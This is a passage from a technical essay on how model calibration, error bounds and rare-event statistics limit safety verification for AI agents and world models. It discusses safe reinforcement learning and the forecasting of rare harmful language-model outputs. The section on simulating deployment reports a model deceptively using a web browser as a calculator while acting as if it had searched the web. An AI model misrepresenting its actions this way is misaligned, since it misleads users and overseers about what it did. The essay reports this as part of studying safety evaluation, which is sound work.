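Malik and colleagues acknowledge that such a constant forecast is calibrated but useless. It can also be dangerous when used for verification. Their training procedure reduces the problem by repeatedly running the agent, adding the new transitions to the data and refitting both the model and the correction. In their experiments this usually increased the reward. But the agent still plans each new policy with a model calibrated on data from earlier policies. Planning can worsen this mismatch because it tends to favor actions whose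 risk the model underestimates.

### Harm that depends on time

A calibrated model can also give the wrong risk when the policy never changes. Suppose a machine part fails exactly every 1,000 steps, and a mechanic replaces it immediately. A model that always predicts a failure probability of 0.001 per step is calibrated in the long run.

| Run | Model | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| 500 steps, starting with a new part | 39% | 0% |
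| 500 steps, starting with a part of random age | 39% | 50% |
| 1,000 steps | 63% | 100% |

The theorem of Malik and colleagues still holds, because the model correctly predicts an average of one failure per 1,000 steps. But the model treats failures at different steps as independent, so over 1,000 steps it gives a 37% chance of no failure, a 37% chance of one and a 26% chance of more than one. Adding the part's age to the state would let a model represent the real pattern.

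A verifier can avoid understating the risk here by adding up the step probabilities. The probability of at least one failure is never higher than the expected number of failures, which the calibrated model predicts correctly for this policy if the part's starting age is random. The sum is 1,000 × 0.001 = 1, so the bound is correct but uninformative. Adding the probabilities does not help if the policy changes. For the robot that always takes route A, the sum over 100 steps is only 0.1.

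Calibration would be enough if it held separately at each step of the run and the state included the flag for past harm. The model's distribution of states would then match the real one at every step. But checking this requires many complete runs of the same policy, and an engineer who has those runs can measure the frequency of harm directly.

### An error bound that holds for whole runs

A limit on the model's error at each state and action avoids these problems, because errors in opposite directions cannot cancel. Suppose the total variation distance between the model's next-state distribution and the true one is at most e at every state and action that the policy can reach. Then the probability of any event within H steps differs between the model and reality by at most

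1 − (1 − e)ᴴ

which is never more than He.

To see why, imagine a simulated run and a real run that start in the same state. If two distributions are a distance e apart, we can draw one next state from each so that the two agree with probability 1 − e. While the runs are in the same state, the policy can take the same action in both, so the argument applies again at the next step. The runs therefore agree for all H steps with probability at least (1 − e)ᴴ. Harm can happen in one run but not the other only if they have separated.

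Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, prove a more general version in which the two systems can have different states, as long as matching states behave almost alike. They also show that no smaller bound holds in general. If one system never fails and another fails with probability e at each step, their chances of failure within H steps differ by exactly 1 − (1 − e)ᴴ. The proof covers systems without actions, but Bian and Abate note that it extends to systems with actions by considering every policy.

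The bound grows quickly with the number of steps:

| Largest error per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.6% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 0.001 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.0001 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

The warehouse robot had a verified collision risk of 1.98% and a limit of 2%, which leaves a margin of 0.0002. Staying within that margin over 100 steps would require every next-state distribution to be accurate to about two parts in a million.

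Actual errors are often much smaller than the bound. Bian and Abate test their bound on a weather model with continuous humidity, which they approximate with a simpler model that has 1,000 humidity levels. The simpler model gives a 36.54% chance of two consecutive rainy days within the next three. The exact probability is 36.58%, a difference of 0.04 percentage points, while the bound allows a difference of 0.3.

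A verifier can tighten the bound by weighting the model's error at each state by how often the policy visits that state. The difference in risk is at most the sum, over all steps, of the expected error at the states the policy visits in the model. In the warehouse example, the robot's true collision probability near a person was 0.03 and the model's was 0.01, so the model's error was 0.02 near a person and zero elsewhere. Over 100 steps, the uniform bound on the difference in risk is 87 percentage points. But in the model the robot is near a person only about 1.9 times in 100 steps, so the weighted bound is about 3.9 percentage points, compared with an actual difference of about 3.7.

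The error bound also has to cover every event, including those that distinguish states that look alike. Bian and Abate examine a weaker definition that compares only the probabilities of whole groups of linked states. They construct a chain of states in which each behaves almost like its neighbor, but the two ends behave in opposite ways. One system moves to the first state in the chain and the other to the last. These moves look the same when only groups are compared, yet one system then reaches the target for certain and the other never does.

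### What the guaranteed-safe formula requires

The formula (1 − ε)ⁿ from Dalrymple and colleagues is the same result for a policy that never causes harm in the model, where ε is the error per step. If the verifier proves only that the risk in the model is at most p, the real risk is at most p + 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ.

The formula is valid only if ε limits the probability of an error at each step whatever has happened before. For example, suppose a part of unknown age fails every 1,000 steps, but the model assumes it never fails. Before the run starts, the probability that the model will be wrong at any given step is 0.001. The formula then gives 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37% confidence that no failure will occur in 1,000 steps, although one is certain. The probability of failure at the next step rises as the part keeps working, so 0.001 is not a valid limit later in the run. The simpler expression 1 − nε doesn't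 require this condition and correctly gives zero.

The average error over the calibration set is not a valid choice of ε either. In the two-route example, the constant forecast is wrong by 0.019 on route A and 0.001 on route B, an average of 0.0019 over the data. With this average as ε, the upper limit on risk for a robot that always takes route A is 9.5% + 17.3% = 27%, but its true risk is 87%.

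Calibration therefore does not supply the ε that a guarantee needs. When most states occur at most once in the data, an engineer also cannot estimate the error at every state and action from the data alone, for the same reason that distribution-free methods cannot guarantee coverage for individual inputs. Such an estimate requires further assumptions, for example about how smoothly the dynamics vary.

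### The calibrated-model assumption in safe reinforcement learning

Researchers who design agents that stay safe while learning often assume a "calibrated model", but they mean something much stronger than calibrated probabilities. Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause (2020), in *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning*, give a typical definition. The next state is f(s, a) plus random noise, where the function f is unknown. After t rounds of data collection, a statistical model provides an estimate μ_t(s, a) of this function and an uncertainty σ_t(s, a). The model is calibrated if there are numbers β_t such that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

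|f(s, a) − μ_t(s, a)| ≤ β_t σ_t(s, a)

for every state, every action and every round at once. When the state has several components, the inequality must hold for each.

Suppose the uncertainty about a robot's next position is 10 cm, β is 3 and δ is 0.05. The assumption then gives a band of 30 cm around the estimate, and a 95% chance that bands of this kind contain the noise-free next position at every state and time. Ordinary 95% prediction intervals miss in 5% of cases, so if the misses are independent, the chance of 100 steps without one is 0.6%.

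Some models provably meet the assumption. A Gaussian process does so if f belongs to a class of functions determined by the process's kernel and has a bounded norm in that class, which roughly means that f is smooth enough. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) relies on this result for its proof of safe exploration, and *SOMBRL* (2025) uses the same definition and result. But the proof needs a limit on how irregular f is, and someone has to justify that limit for the real system.

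Neural networks have no such proof, and several papers suggest recalibration instead. Curi and colleagues write that networks "can be re-calibrated to satisfy" the assumption, citing Kuleshov and colleagues on quantile recalibration. As and colleagues recommend the same method for Bayesian neural networks. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) cites it as a way to achieve calibration empirically. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh, 2026) cites Malik and colleagues for the claim that one-step predictions can be recalibrated. Its experiments use an ensemble of networks, and its description of the ensemble includes no recalibration step.

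Even with an unlimited calibration set, these citations leave a gap, because quantile recalibration makes coverage correct on average over the calibration data, while the assumption concerns every state and action. Even if every error in the calibration set is below 2σ, the error at a state the agent has never visited might be 10σ, so β = 2 could be too small. The agent also changes its policy as it learns, so it keeps reaching new states.

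Quantile recalibration also checks predictions against observed outcomes, which include noise, but the band has to contain the noise-free function f. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 10 cm, and the model's estimate of f is 3 cm too high in half of the states and 3 cm too low in the rest. If the model predicts a total standard deviation of 10.4 cm, its PIT values are almost perfectly uniform. But if its standard deviation for f alone is 1 cm and β is 2, the band extends only 2 cm either side of the estimate and doesn't contain f in any state.

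The safety theorems state the assumption openly, so they are not wrong. The problem arises when someone applies them to a recalibrated network. Luo and Ma (2022), in *Learning Barrier Certificates*, are more cautious and describe obtaining a provably calibrated dynamics model as a "challenging open question", especially when conditions change.

### Sets in place of probabilities

A defender of guaranteed-safe AI could reply that the verifier does not need exact probabilities. The model can instead give a set of possibilities large enough to include the truth, and the verifier can check the worst case. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) argues that if every next state in the set is safe, and the set contains the true next state, then the true next state is safe.

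Luo and Ma extend this to whole runs with a barrier certificate, a function h that is negative at every unsafe state and at least zero at the starting state. Whenever h is at least zero at a state, it must also be at least zero at every next state in the model's set. The system then never reaches an unsafe state. If the sets are valid at all states and actions, the guarantee also holds for a new policy once the verifier has checked that policy against them.

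Sets of probabilities work in a similar way. Suppose an engineer can establish that the harm probability per step is at most 3% on route A and at most 0.01% on route B. The worst-case probability of harm over 100 steps is then 95% for A and 1% for B, whereas the constant forecast gave 9.5% for both. Both bounds hold, including on route A, where the true risk is 87%, so the verifier would correctly reject A and could accept B.

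Several of the safety theorems bound the real cost by the highest cost among a set of plausible models. If the calibrated-model assumption holds, the true dynamics are in that set with probability at least 1 − δ, so the bound holds with at least that probability. But the assumption requires the model's prediction sets to contain the truth everywhere, which neither recalibration nor conformal prediction establishes. Sets with 99% average coverage would still miss about once in every 100 steps.

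Larger sets are more likely to contain the truth, but they can make safety harder to verify. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) includes a safety theorem for models that output sets of states, with the caveat that far from the observed data a set may have to contain so many states that no action qualifies as safe. Luo and Ma note that larger sets shrink the region that a barrier certificate can cover. In practice, their set contains only the average predictions of several networks, which they call a coarse approximation. Their agent had no safety violations in four simulated tasks with two to four state variables, but they do not offer this as a formal guarantee.

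An agent also needs a safe policy to start from. As and colleagues assume that at least one is already known, because a guarantee without any prior knowledge would be unrealistic. Wendl and colleagues assume a safe backup policy, and their agent switches to it whenever the cost so far plus a pessimistic estimate of the backup policy's future cost would reach the safety budget.

Finding the worst model in the set is computationally infeasible in their setting, so they add a penalty to the cost of each step that grows with the model's uncertainty. In their theorem, the penalty is the uncertainty multiplied by

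C × γ/(1 − γ) × (1 + √d) β/σ

where C is at least the highest possible cost of a step, d is the number of state variables and σ is now the standard deviation of the noise. With C = 1, γ = 0.99, d = 4, β = 2 and σ = 0.1, the multiplier is 5,940. An uncertainty of only 0.01 then adds about 59 to the estimated cost of a step, although no real step can cost more than 1. With these values, the agent would rely on the backup policy almost everywhere until its model became extremely accurate.

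Long episodes can also weaken such guarantees. Ganguly and colleagues bound an agent's total safety violations during learning when an adversary also influences the environment. Their bound includes a factor raised to the power of the number of steps in an episode. If that factor is 2, the result is about a million for a 20-step episode.

People are especially hard to model, and Dalrymple and colleagues suggest giving the verifier a set of possible behaviors for each person, without probabilities. The verifier must then show that the system is safe for every behavior in the set. For the warehouse robot, a set of every physically possible movement would include stepping in front of the robot at any moment. The verifier could then certify only policies that make the robot move very slowly or stop whenever someone is near.

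## Statistical limits when the harmful event is rare or unobserved

The record of past trials is the obvious source for worst-case limits such as "at most 3% per step on route A", but it provides little evidence about rare harm. Suppose a harm event has a probability of 1 in 100,000 per trial, and the calibration set contains 10,000 pairs of predictions and outcomes. About 90% of such sets contain no harm events, so the observed frequency is zero. The rest contain at least one, and nearly always exactly one, so the observed frequency is at least ten times too high.

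### How many trials a small probability requires

Quantile recalibration estimates the whole map R from the PIT values, and the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality limits the error. With n independent PIT values, the probability that the estimated map is off by more than ε at any level is at most

2 exp(−2nε²)

With 10,000 forecast-outcome pairs, a corrected tail probability has a margin of error of 1.4 percentage points at 95% confidence. For a corrected probability of 1 in 100,000, that margin is more than a thousand times the probability itself. Shrinking the margin to 1 in 100,000 would take about 18 billion pairs.

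The inequality covers every level at once, which makes it very loose in the tail. A calculation for one event does much better. If harm has probability p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n, so after n harmless trials an engineer can rule out higher values with 95% confidence. Each observed event raises the limit:

| Harm events observed | 95% upper limit from 10,000 trials | Trials needed to certify 1 in 100,000 |
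|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.030% | 300,000 |
| 1 | 0.047% | 474,000 |
| 2 | 0.063% | 630,000 |
| 3 | 0.078% | 775,000 |

For the warehouse robot, 10,000 harmless steps give an upper bound of 0.03% on the risk per step. Over 100 steps, this bound adds up to 3%, which exceeds the 2% in the specification.

A system that only just meets the standard will usually fail the test. If its true risk is exactly 1 in 100,000, it has a 95% chance of causing at least one harm event in 300,000 trials. A system ten times safer passes 74% of the time. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% takes about 690,000 harmless trials in total.

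These figures assume that the trials are independent and take place under deployment conditions. Steps in the same run share a floor, a battery and the people nearby, so 300,000 steps from 3,000 runs may carry little more information than 3,000 independent trials. An engineer can count whole runs instead, but 3,000 runs without harm only support an upper bound of 0.1% on the risk per run.

### What each correction does to the tail

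With two classes, temperature scaling changes a small probability p to roughly p^(1/T). A harm probability of 0.0001 becomes about 0.01 at T = 2 and 0.00001 at T = 0.8. Even raising T from 1 to 1.1 nearly triples a probability of 0.00001. These changes occur even if the calibration set contained no harmful events and ordinary errors determined T.

Harmless cases provide some evidence about T. If T = 2 gave 10,000 harmless cases a harm probability of 1% each, the total log loss would rise by about 100, so fitting would rule out that temperature. But the loss barely changes between one very small harm probability and another. Cutting 10,000 harm probabilities from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 million lowers the total loss by only 0.1, about as much as raising one correct forecast from 50% to 55%. A few ordinary cases can therefore outweigh all the evidence about harm in the calibration set. The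 restriction T ≥ 1, one of the remedies that Mattei and Loureiro describe, at least prevents the correction from lowering the probability of the least likely class.

Isotonic regression assigns a probability of exactly zero to any block of calibration data that contains no harmful events. *Improving the Finite Sample Estimation of Average Treatment Effects* points out the same problem in a 2024 analysis of calibrated treatment probabilities. Economists notice the zeros because they divide by these probabilities, which breaks the calculation. In verification, where probabilities are multiplied along each path, a zero removes every path through that transition from the computed risk without causing an error, however many steps the robot takes.

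Quantile recalibration with an empirical step function assigns zero probability beyond the most extreme PIT value in the calibration set. The linear version avoids the zero by multiplying every probability in the far tail by the same factor. Even if the original model was perfect, this factor varies randomly between calibration sets, and for 90% of them it lies between about 1/3 and 20. More data moves the affected region farther into the tail but does not narrow this range.

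The upper limit of the conformal band in this region is 1/(n + 1), or about 1 in 10,000 for n = 10,000. That figure is correct on average over calibration sets, but it is not a confidence limit. A system with a true risk of 3 in 10,000 has a 5% chance of producing 10,000 harmless trials.

EMOS with a normal distribution never assigns an event zero probability, but its tail probabilities are very sensitive to the fitted spread. Increasing the standard deviation by 10% raises the probability of exceeding a threshold originally five standard deviations above the mean from about 0.3 to 2.7 in a million. An error of that size is realistic for a small calibration set, since 40 independent cases determine a standard deviation only to within about 11%.

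With 10,000 calibration cases, the estimated spread is accurate to about 1%, but the shape of the tail remains an assumption. If one outcome in 20,000 comes from a normal distribution five times as wide, perhaps because a sensor occasionally fails, the probability of exceeding five standard deviations is almost 30 times what the original distribution gives. There is a 61% chance that the calibration set contains no outcome from the wider distribution.

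### Why good scores do not reveal a wrong tail

Engineers normally detect a bad correction by its score on fresh data, but this hardly works when the harm is rare. If the true probability is 1 in 100,000, a forecast of zero has an expected Brier score only 10⁻¹⁰ worse than the correct forecast.

Other proper scoring rules share the Brier score's problem. In *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025) cite a proof that no proper scoring rule can reliably separate the true distribution from forecasts with the wrong tail behavior. They extend the result to several scoring rules used together.

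They propose checking the tail directly, which amounts to requiring outcome-conditional calibration above a threshold as the threshold rises. Their "misinformed" forecaster shows why it is not enough for outcomes to exceed the threshold as often as predicted. Each day's outcome follows an exponential distribution with a randomly drawn rate, and the forecaster issues an exponential distribution with a rate drawn independently from the same population. The average predicted probability of exceeding the threshold is therefore correct at every threshold. But extreme outcomes come mostly from days with an unusually long tail, which the forecaster cannot identify, so the forecasts greatly underestimate how extreme those outcomes will be.

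Allen, Koh and colleagues wrote in 2025 that methods for recalibrating tails did not yet exist. Wessel and Allen's outcome-conditional method now corrects a chosen range of outcomes, but it has no data to fit if the calibration set contains no outcomes in that range.

### Smoothing and priors

The simplest way to avoid estimating a probability of zero is to add imaginary events to the count. Laplace smoothing estimates the probability as (K + 1)/(N + 2) after K events in N trials, and Jeffreys smoothing uses (K + ½)/(N + 1). After 10,000 harmless trials, these give about 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20,000. Both are reasonable defaults, but when no events have been observed, each estimate depends only on the number of trials, however dangerous the system is.

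A Bayesian prior can include knowledge from outside the trials. Suppose an engineer's prior has a mean of 1 in 100,000 and carries as much weight as about 100,000 harmless trials. After 10,000 more harmless trials, the mean falls only to 1 in 110,000. The engineer has certified roughly the desired figure, but almost all the support for it came from the prior. A verifier that uses this figure should treat the prior as one of the proof's assumptions.

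Venn-Abers prediction corrects isotonic regression without a prior by applying the idea behind conformal bands to a yes-or-no event. Vovk and Petej (2012), in *Venn-Abers Predictors*, fit the regression twice, with the new case labeled first as harmless and then as harmful, and report both probabilities. One of the two is calibrated if the cases are exchangeable, which Angelopoulos and colleagues also assume.

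If a calibration set contains no harmful events, the lower probability is 0 and the upper probability is 1/(m + 1), where m is the number of calibration cases with a forecast at least as high as the new one. For a new case that looks safer than all 10,000 calibration cases, the upper probability is about 1 in 10,000. For one that looks riskier than all of them, it is 1, so the interval covers every possible probability, which is sensible because no past case looked as risky. Vovk and Petej give formulas for combining the pair into one probability, which is never 0 or 1.

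### Extreme-value tails

When harm means exceeding a limit, such as a force or a temperature, milder outcomes contain information about it. Extreme value theory shows that, for many distributions, the amount y by which an outcome exceeds a high threshold approximately follows a generalized Pareto distribution:

P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ sets the spread of the excesses, and the shape ξ determines how fast the tail falls. A positive ξ gives a heavy tail, ξ = 0 gives an exponential one, and a negative ξ gives a tail that ends at a maximum value.

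An engineer with 10,000 cases might fit this formula to the top 1%, which leaves 100 outcomes. If ξ is near zero, its standard error is then about 0.1. Suppose the estimate is 0 and harm lies 6.9σ above the threshold. Holding σ fixed, changing the shape by two standard errors in either direction gives very different risks:

| Shape ξ | Estimated probability of harm |
|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 in 100,000 |
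| 0.2 | 13 in 100,000 |

*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) reports errors of this kind. A pilot study compared the toxicity of a language model's text with and without noise in the model's inputs. With 2,000 prompts and 100 exceedances per condition, the estimated tail shape was 0.69 without noise and 0.97 with it, and a goodness-of-fit test detected no problem. With 30,000 prompts per condition, the estimates were 0.907 and 0.916, which reduced the difference from 0.28 to 0.009. Zhou calculates that reliably detecting a difference of 0.1 takes at least 1,570 exceedances per condition.

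Even the larger shape estimates were misleading, because the toxicity scores could not exceed 1 and many were close to that limit. When Zhou converted the scores to log odds and used a higher threshold, the estimated shape parameters for all four models tested were between −0.18 and 0, so a tail that had appeared very heavy now appeared light. Anyone extrapolating a tail therefore has to justify the scale of measurement and the threshold as well as the formula.

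### Forecasting failures that evaluations miss

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of extrapolation to rarer harm. Developers may evaluate a language model on a few thousand queries, while users send it billions. Jones and colleagues tried to forecast the riskiest query in a large deployment from a small evaluation in which nothing had gone wrong.

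They measure each query's elicitation probability, the probability that the model responds to it with a particular harmful behavior. A query that produces a refusal every time it is tried may still have an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000. This gives useful information even without an observed failure. The forecast has three steps:

1. Convert each elicitation probability p to the score −log(−log p).
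2. Take the ten highest scores, and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the fraction of queries above each score.
3. Extend the line to the fraction that corresponds to the size of the deployment.

Suppose the riskiest 1% of queries have elicitation probabilities p of at least 1 in a million, and the riskiest 0.1% at least 1 in 10,000. Between these two thresholds, −log p falls by a third. A straight-line extrapolation assumes that it falls by a third again each time the fraction of queries shrinks tenfold, so the riskiest 0.01% would have probabilities of at least 0.2%, and the riskiest 0.001% at least 1.7%.

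In the main experiment, a model generated 100,000 queries asking for instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries from evaluations of 100 to 1,000. They compared their method with one that fits a normal distribution to all the scores:

| Result | Line through the ten highest scores | Normal distribution for all scores |
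|---|---|---|
| Average error for the riskiest query, in orders of magnitude | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Average error for the frequency of high-risk queries, in orders of magnitude | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.3 to 4.0 |

The forecasts for the riskiest query were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% when extrapolating from 900 queries to 90,000. This is impressive for events absent from the evaluation. But if the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude covers the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts were also too low a third of the time, so they do not provide an upper bound, and a verifier would need to add a margin.

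Most of these tests used the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little computation. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled responses and checked them for a key term. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50%. They did not test any change in the kind of queries, and no deployment was more than a thousand times larger than its evaluation.

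Later tests gave mixed results. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) predicted worst-case risks well on 7,725 rewritten harmful queries, but this was a much shorter extrapolation because it used 30% of the queries to forecast the other 70%.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied the ten-score method to real user prompts marked as toxic to forecast the risk that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven language models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

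They attribute some of the error to noise in the highest scores, which tends to make the forecast too high. A curved tail can make it too high or too low. The forecast is too low when deployment includes a rare, dangerous kind of input that the evaluation set lacks. In one of their experiments, specially optimized attacks made up 0.32% of prompts. At that rate, an evaluation of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none, while a deployment of 891 has a 94% chance of containing at least one.

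Applying a linear correction to the forecasts afterwards, fitted on other sets of prompts, reduced their squared error only by a factor of less than 6, while retraining the model to make its tail predictable reduced it by a factor of about 60. Schwarzer and Niekum argue that if a model's behavior on common inputs reveals little about its behavior on rare ones, no forecaster who sees only common inputs can succeed. The same argument applies to a recalibration map fitted on ordinary outcomes.

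### Importance sampling and near misses

Engineers who have a simulator can estimate the probability of a rare event without waiting for it to happen. Estimating a probability of 1 in 100,000 to within about 10% takes roughly 10 million ordinary simulations. Importance sampling instead draws from an altered simulator in which harm is common, and weights each result by its probability in the original simulator divided by its probability in the altered one. In the ideal case, where harm occurs in half the altered runs and every harmful run has the same weight, 100 runs give the same precision.

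Angell and colleagues estimated the probability of rare harmful responses from language models by adding a vector to the model's internal activations that made such responses more likely. With 500 samples, they could estimate harm probabilities near 1 in 10,000, and overall they needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reports relative standard errors of about 1% for failure rates between 0.01% and 0.1%.

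The altered model must be able to produce every harmful outcome that the original can. If it almost never produces one kind of harm, the estimate will usually be too low, and the results will not show the error. The method also needs a reliable way to recognize harm, and Angell and colleagues warn that the language models they use as judges make mistakes.

Splitting estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. If a tenth of the runs at each stage reach the next level of severity, the probability of reaching the fifth level is 1 in 100,000, and each stage's fraction is easy to estimate. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used splitting to estimate how often artificial prompts cause extremely long responses, with as few as 200 evaluations. They caution that the result holds for their distribution of prompts and does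 not estimate how often the behavior occurs in real use.

Importance sampling and splitting efficiently compute a world model's probability of harm, but they cannot show that the model is right. If isotonic regression has set a transition's probability to zero, simulations from the model will never include that transition, even if it can happen in reality.

Near misses can supply real-world evidence, but counting them lowers the limit on collision probability only if the engineer also learns more about what follows them. Suppose the robot comes within 10 cm of a person in 100 of 10,000 trials and never hits anyone. Near misses happen in about 1% of trials, and the 3/n rule limits the chance that one becomes a collision to 3/100. Multiplying the two gives 0.03%, the same limit that the 10,000 harmless trials gave on their own.

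Staged tests can bound the probability that a near miss becomes a collision. If an engineer stages 3,000 near misses with a dummy and none ends in a collision, that probability is at most 0.1% with 95% confidence. If near misses occur in about 1% of ordinary trials, the collision risk per trial is at most about 1 in 100,000, or slightly more after allowing for uncertainty in the 1%. This takes 13,000 trials, 10,000 of them to estimate the near-miss rate, instead of the 300,000 needed to establish the same limit directly. The limit holds only if the staged near misses resemble real ones and every collision begins with a near miss of this type.

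### Rare harm and harm that has never occurred

If people have seen a harmful event even a few times, they can study its causes, reproduce it in tests and measure how often it happens. The main danger is then that the test conditions are unrealistic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) forecast how often new OpenAI models would misbehave by having them answer prompts from earlier real conversations. The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned a known deception, in which the model used a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2. Most of that error came from differences between the test and real environments, which a larger sample would not have fixed.

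The limit of 3/n still holds for harm that has never occurred, if the trials could have produced it. It even covers hazards nobody has thought of, provided someone would recognize the harm. Suppose the floor is wet in 1 of 10,000 trials and a wet floor causes a collision one time in ten, so the overall risk is 1 in 100,000. Ten thousand trials have a 37% chance of including no wet floor, but 300,000 trials would include about 30 wet floors and three collisions.

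The limit no longer applies if the robot moves to a site where the floor is wet in 1 of 100 trials. The risk there is 1 in 1,000, a hundred times higher, even though nothing was wrong with the original trials. Engineers can measure the risk on wet floors separately and adjust for the new site, but this works only for hazards they know about.

Williams and colleagues similarly distinguish rare failures from failures that depend on a new ability that old conversations do not bring out. A catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million, but deliberately sampling riskier conversations and correcting for the bias might reveal it. Even this would not be enough to reveal the second kind of failure.

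Some harms are missing from the model. If the warehouse model has no state for a falling shelf, temperature scaling has no probability to adjust, and importance sampling has no event to sample more often. An engineer has to add the state and find its probability elsewhere, for example in accident records from other warehouses. Sometimes a physical limit makes the probability unnecessary. If the robot is too light and slow to bring down a shelf, the verifier can rule out that cause of harm without knowing how often the robot hits shelves.

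## Benchmark experiments on held-out and shifted data

Researchers can directly measure how well each correction handles ordinary outcomes, which are plentiful even when harmful ones are rare. In a typical benchmark, they collect predictions from trained models, fit every correction on the same calibration set and score the corrected forecasts on a separate test set. The models don't change, so any difference in score comes from the correction.

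### Classifiers

The broadest comparison for classifiers is *CalArena*, in which Berta and colleagues ran 1,791 experiments, each pairing a trained model with a dataset. Most of the datasets are tabular, and the rest contain images. The main measure is the improvement in Brier score, which also penalizes a method for losing information. The second is the win rate, the average share of competitors, including the uncorrected model, that a method beats.

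For yes-or-no events, the value of recalibration depends strongly on the type of model:

| Models | Experiments | Win rate of the best method | Win rate with no correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical models on tables, such as random forests | 832 | About 0.6 | About 0.5 |
| Advanced models on tables | 314 | Above 0.7 | Below 0.5 |
| Image classifiers | 13 | Above 0.8 | Below 0.2 |

Recalibration clearly helps the image classifiers. For the classical models, no method consistently beats leaving the forecasts alone, probably because many of these models are already close to calibrated and fitting a correction adds random error. The experimental design may also contribute a little, because the predictions used for calibration had already been used to choose each model's settings and so may be slightly better than the model's predictions on new data.

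Quadratic scaling, Platt scaling and beta calibration perform best on average over the three groups. Each method computes the corrected log odds from a smooth formula with two or three fitted numbers. Quadratic scaling, for example, uses γL² + αL + β, where L is the original log odds.

The next table gives average improvements for the 832 experiments with classical models. Negative numbers mean the correction made the forecasts worse. The last column uses the usual binned measure, the expected calibration error (ECE), which here averages the gaps in 15 bins, giving fuller bins more weight.

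| Method | Brier score | Log loss | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic scaling | 0.0036 | 0.013 | 0.009 |
| Centered isotonic regression | 0.0030 | −0.162 | 0.011 |
| Venn-Abers prediction | 0.0028 | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.0024 | 0.013 | 0.007 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.0023 | −0.162 | 0.018 |
| Scaling-binning | −0.0004 | 0.011 | 0.018 |
| Histogram binning, equal counts | −0.0044 | −0.125 | 0.025 |

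The 95% margins on the Brier figures are about ±0.004, so none of these averages differs clearly from zero. The harm from binning is clearer in tasks with several classes, where histogram binning with equal counts worsened the Brier score of classical models by 0.043 ± 0.026.

Centered isotonic regression is a smoothed variant of isotonic regression. It assigns each block's event frequency only to the center of the block and connects the centers with straight lines, so it merges far fewer forecasts. It scored better than the standard version in most groups but slightly worse on images with several classes.

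Of the 19 corrections, only the two isotonic methods and two versions of histogram binning made the log loss worse. All four can output a probability of exactly 0 or 1. If an event happens after a forecast of 0, the Brier penalty is only 1 but the logarithmic penalty is infinite. (The averages are finite, presumably because the software caps the penalty.) Berta and colleagues prefer the Brier score because the logarithmic penalty can be infinite. But a verifier needs to know about such zeros, so log loss is a better guide for that purpose, and by that measure Venn-Abers prediction does better than isotonic regression.

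Flexible formulas easily overfit when there are many classes. For 100 classes, matrix scaling has 10,100 fitted parameters. On image tasks with several classes, it worsened the average Brier score by about 0.10. Structured matrix scaling uses the same formula but penalizes large coefficients, and it improved the score by 0.052, the best result of any method. Temperature scaling, which has one parameter, improved it by 0.041.

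### Why binning looks good on calibration error

Histogram binning with equal counts ranked first on ECE and last on Brier score in the same 832 experiments. One reason is that ECE does not penalize the information lost in binning. Another is that sampling noise raises the ECE of forecasts spread across many bins.

Suppose a perfect forecaster issues probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1 for 1,500 test cases. Each of the 15 bins holds about 100 cases, and random variation alone produces an ECE of about 0.03. A forecaster who always says 50% fills only one bin and has a lower ECE, about 0.01. The Brier score ranks the two correctly, with 0.17 for the perfect forecaster and 0.25 for the constant one.

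The most extreme result in *CalArena* is on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, where histogram binning with equal counts improved the ECE by 0.028 but reduced accuracy by 74 percentage points. The method bins the forecasts for each class separately, and Berta and colleagues used ten bins. The top bin for a class holds a tenth of all images, but only about 0.1% of images belong to that class, so at most about 1% of the images in the bin do. A 95% forecast for the correct class therefore falls to about 1%, and roughly 100 classes tie for first place. The classifier's predictions are then almost random, but its stated confidence is also very low, so its calibration error is small.

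*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) audits recalibration for language models that judge other models' output. It uses the Brier score and log loss as its main measures and ECE only as a secondary one, so that a constant forecast cannot score well.

### Guarantees and benchmark scores

The benchmark results seem to conflict with theory. Histogram binning has the strongest distribution-free guarantee of the methods in the table but scores worst. Scaling-binning, which has a weaker guarantee, scores second worst.

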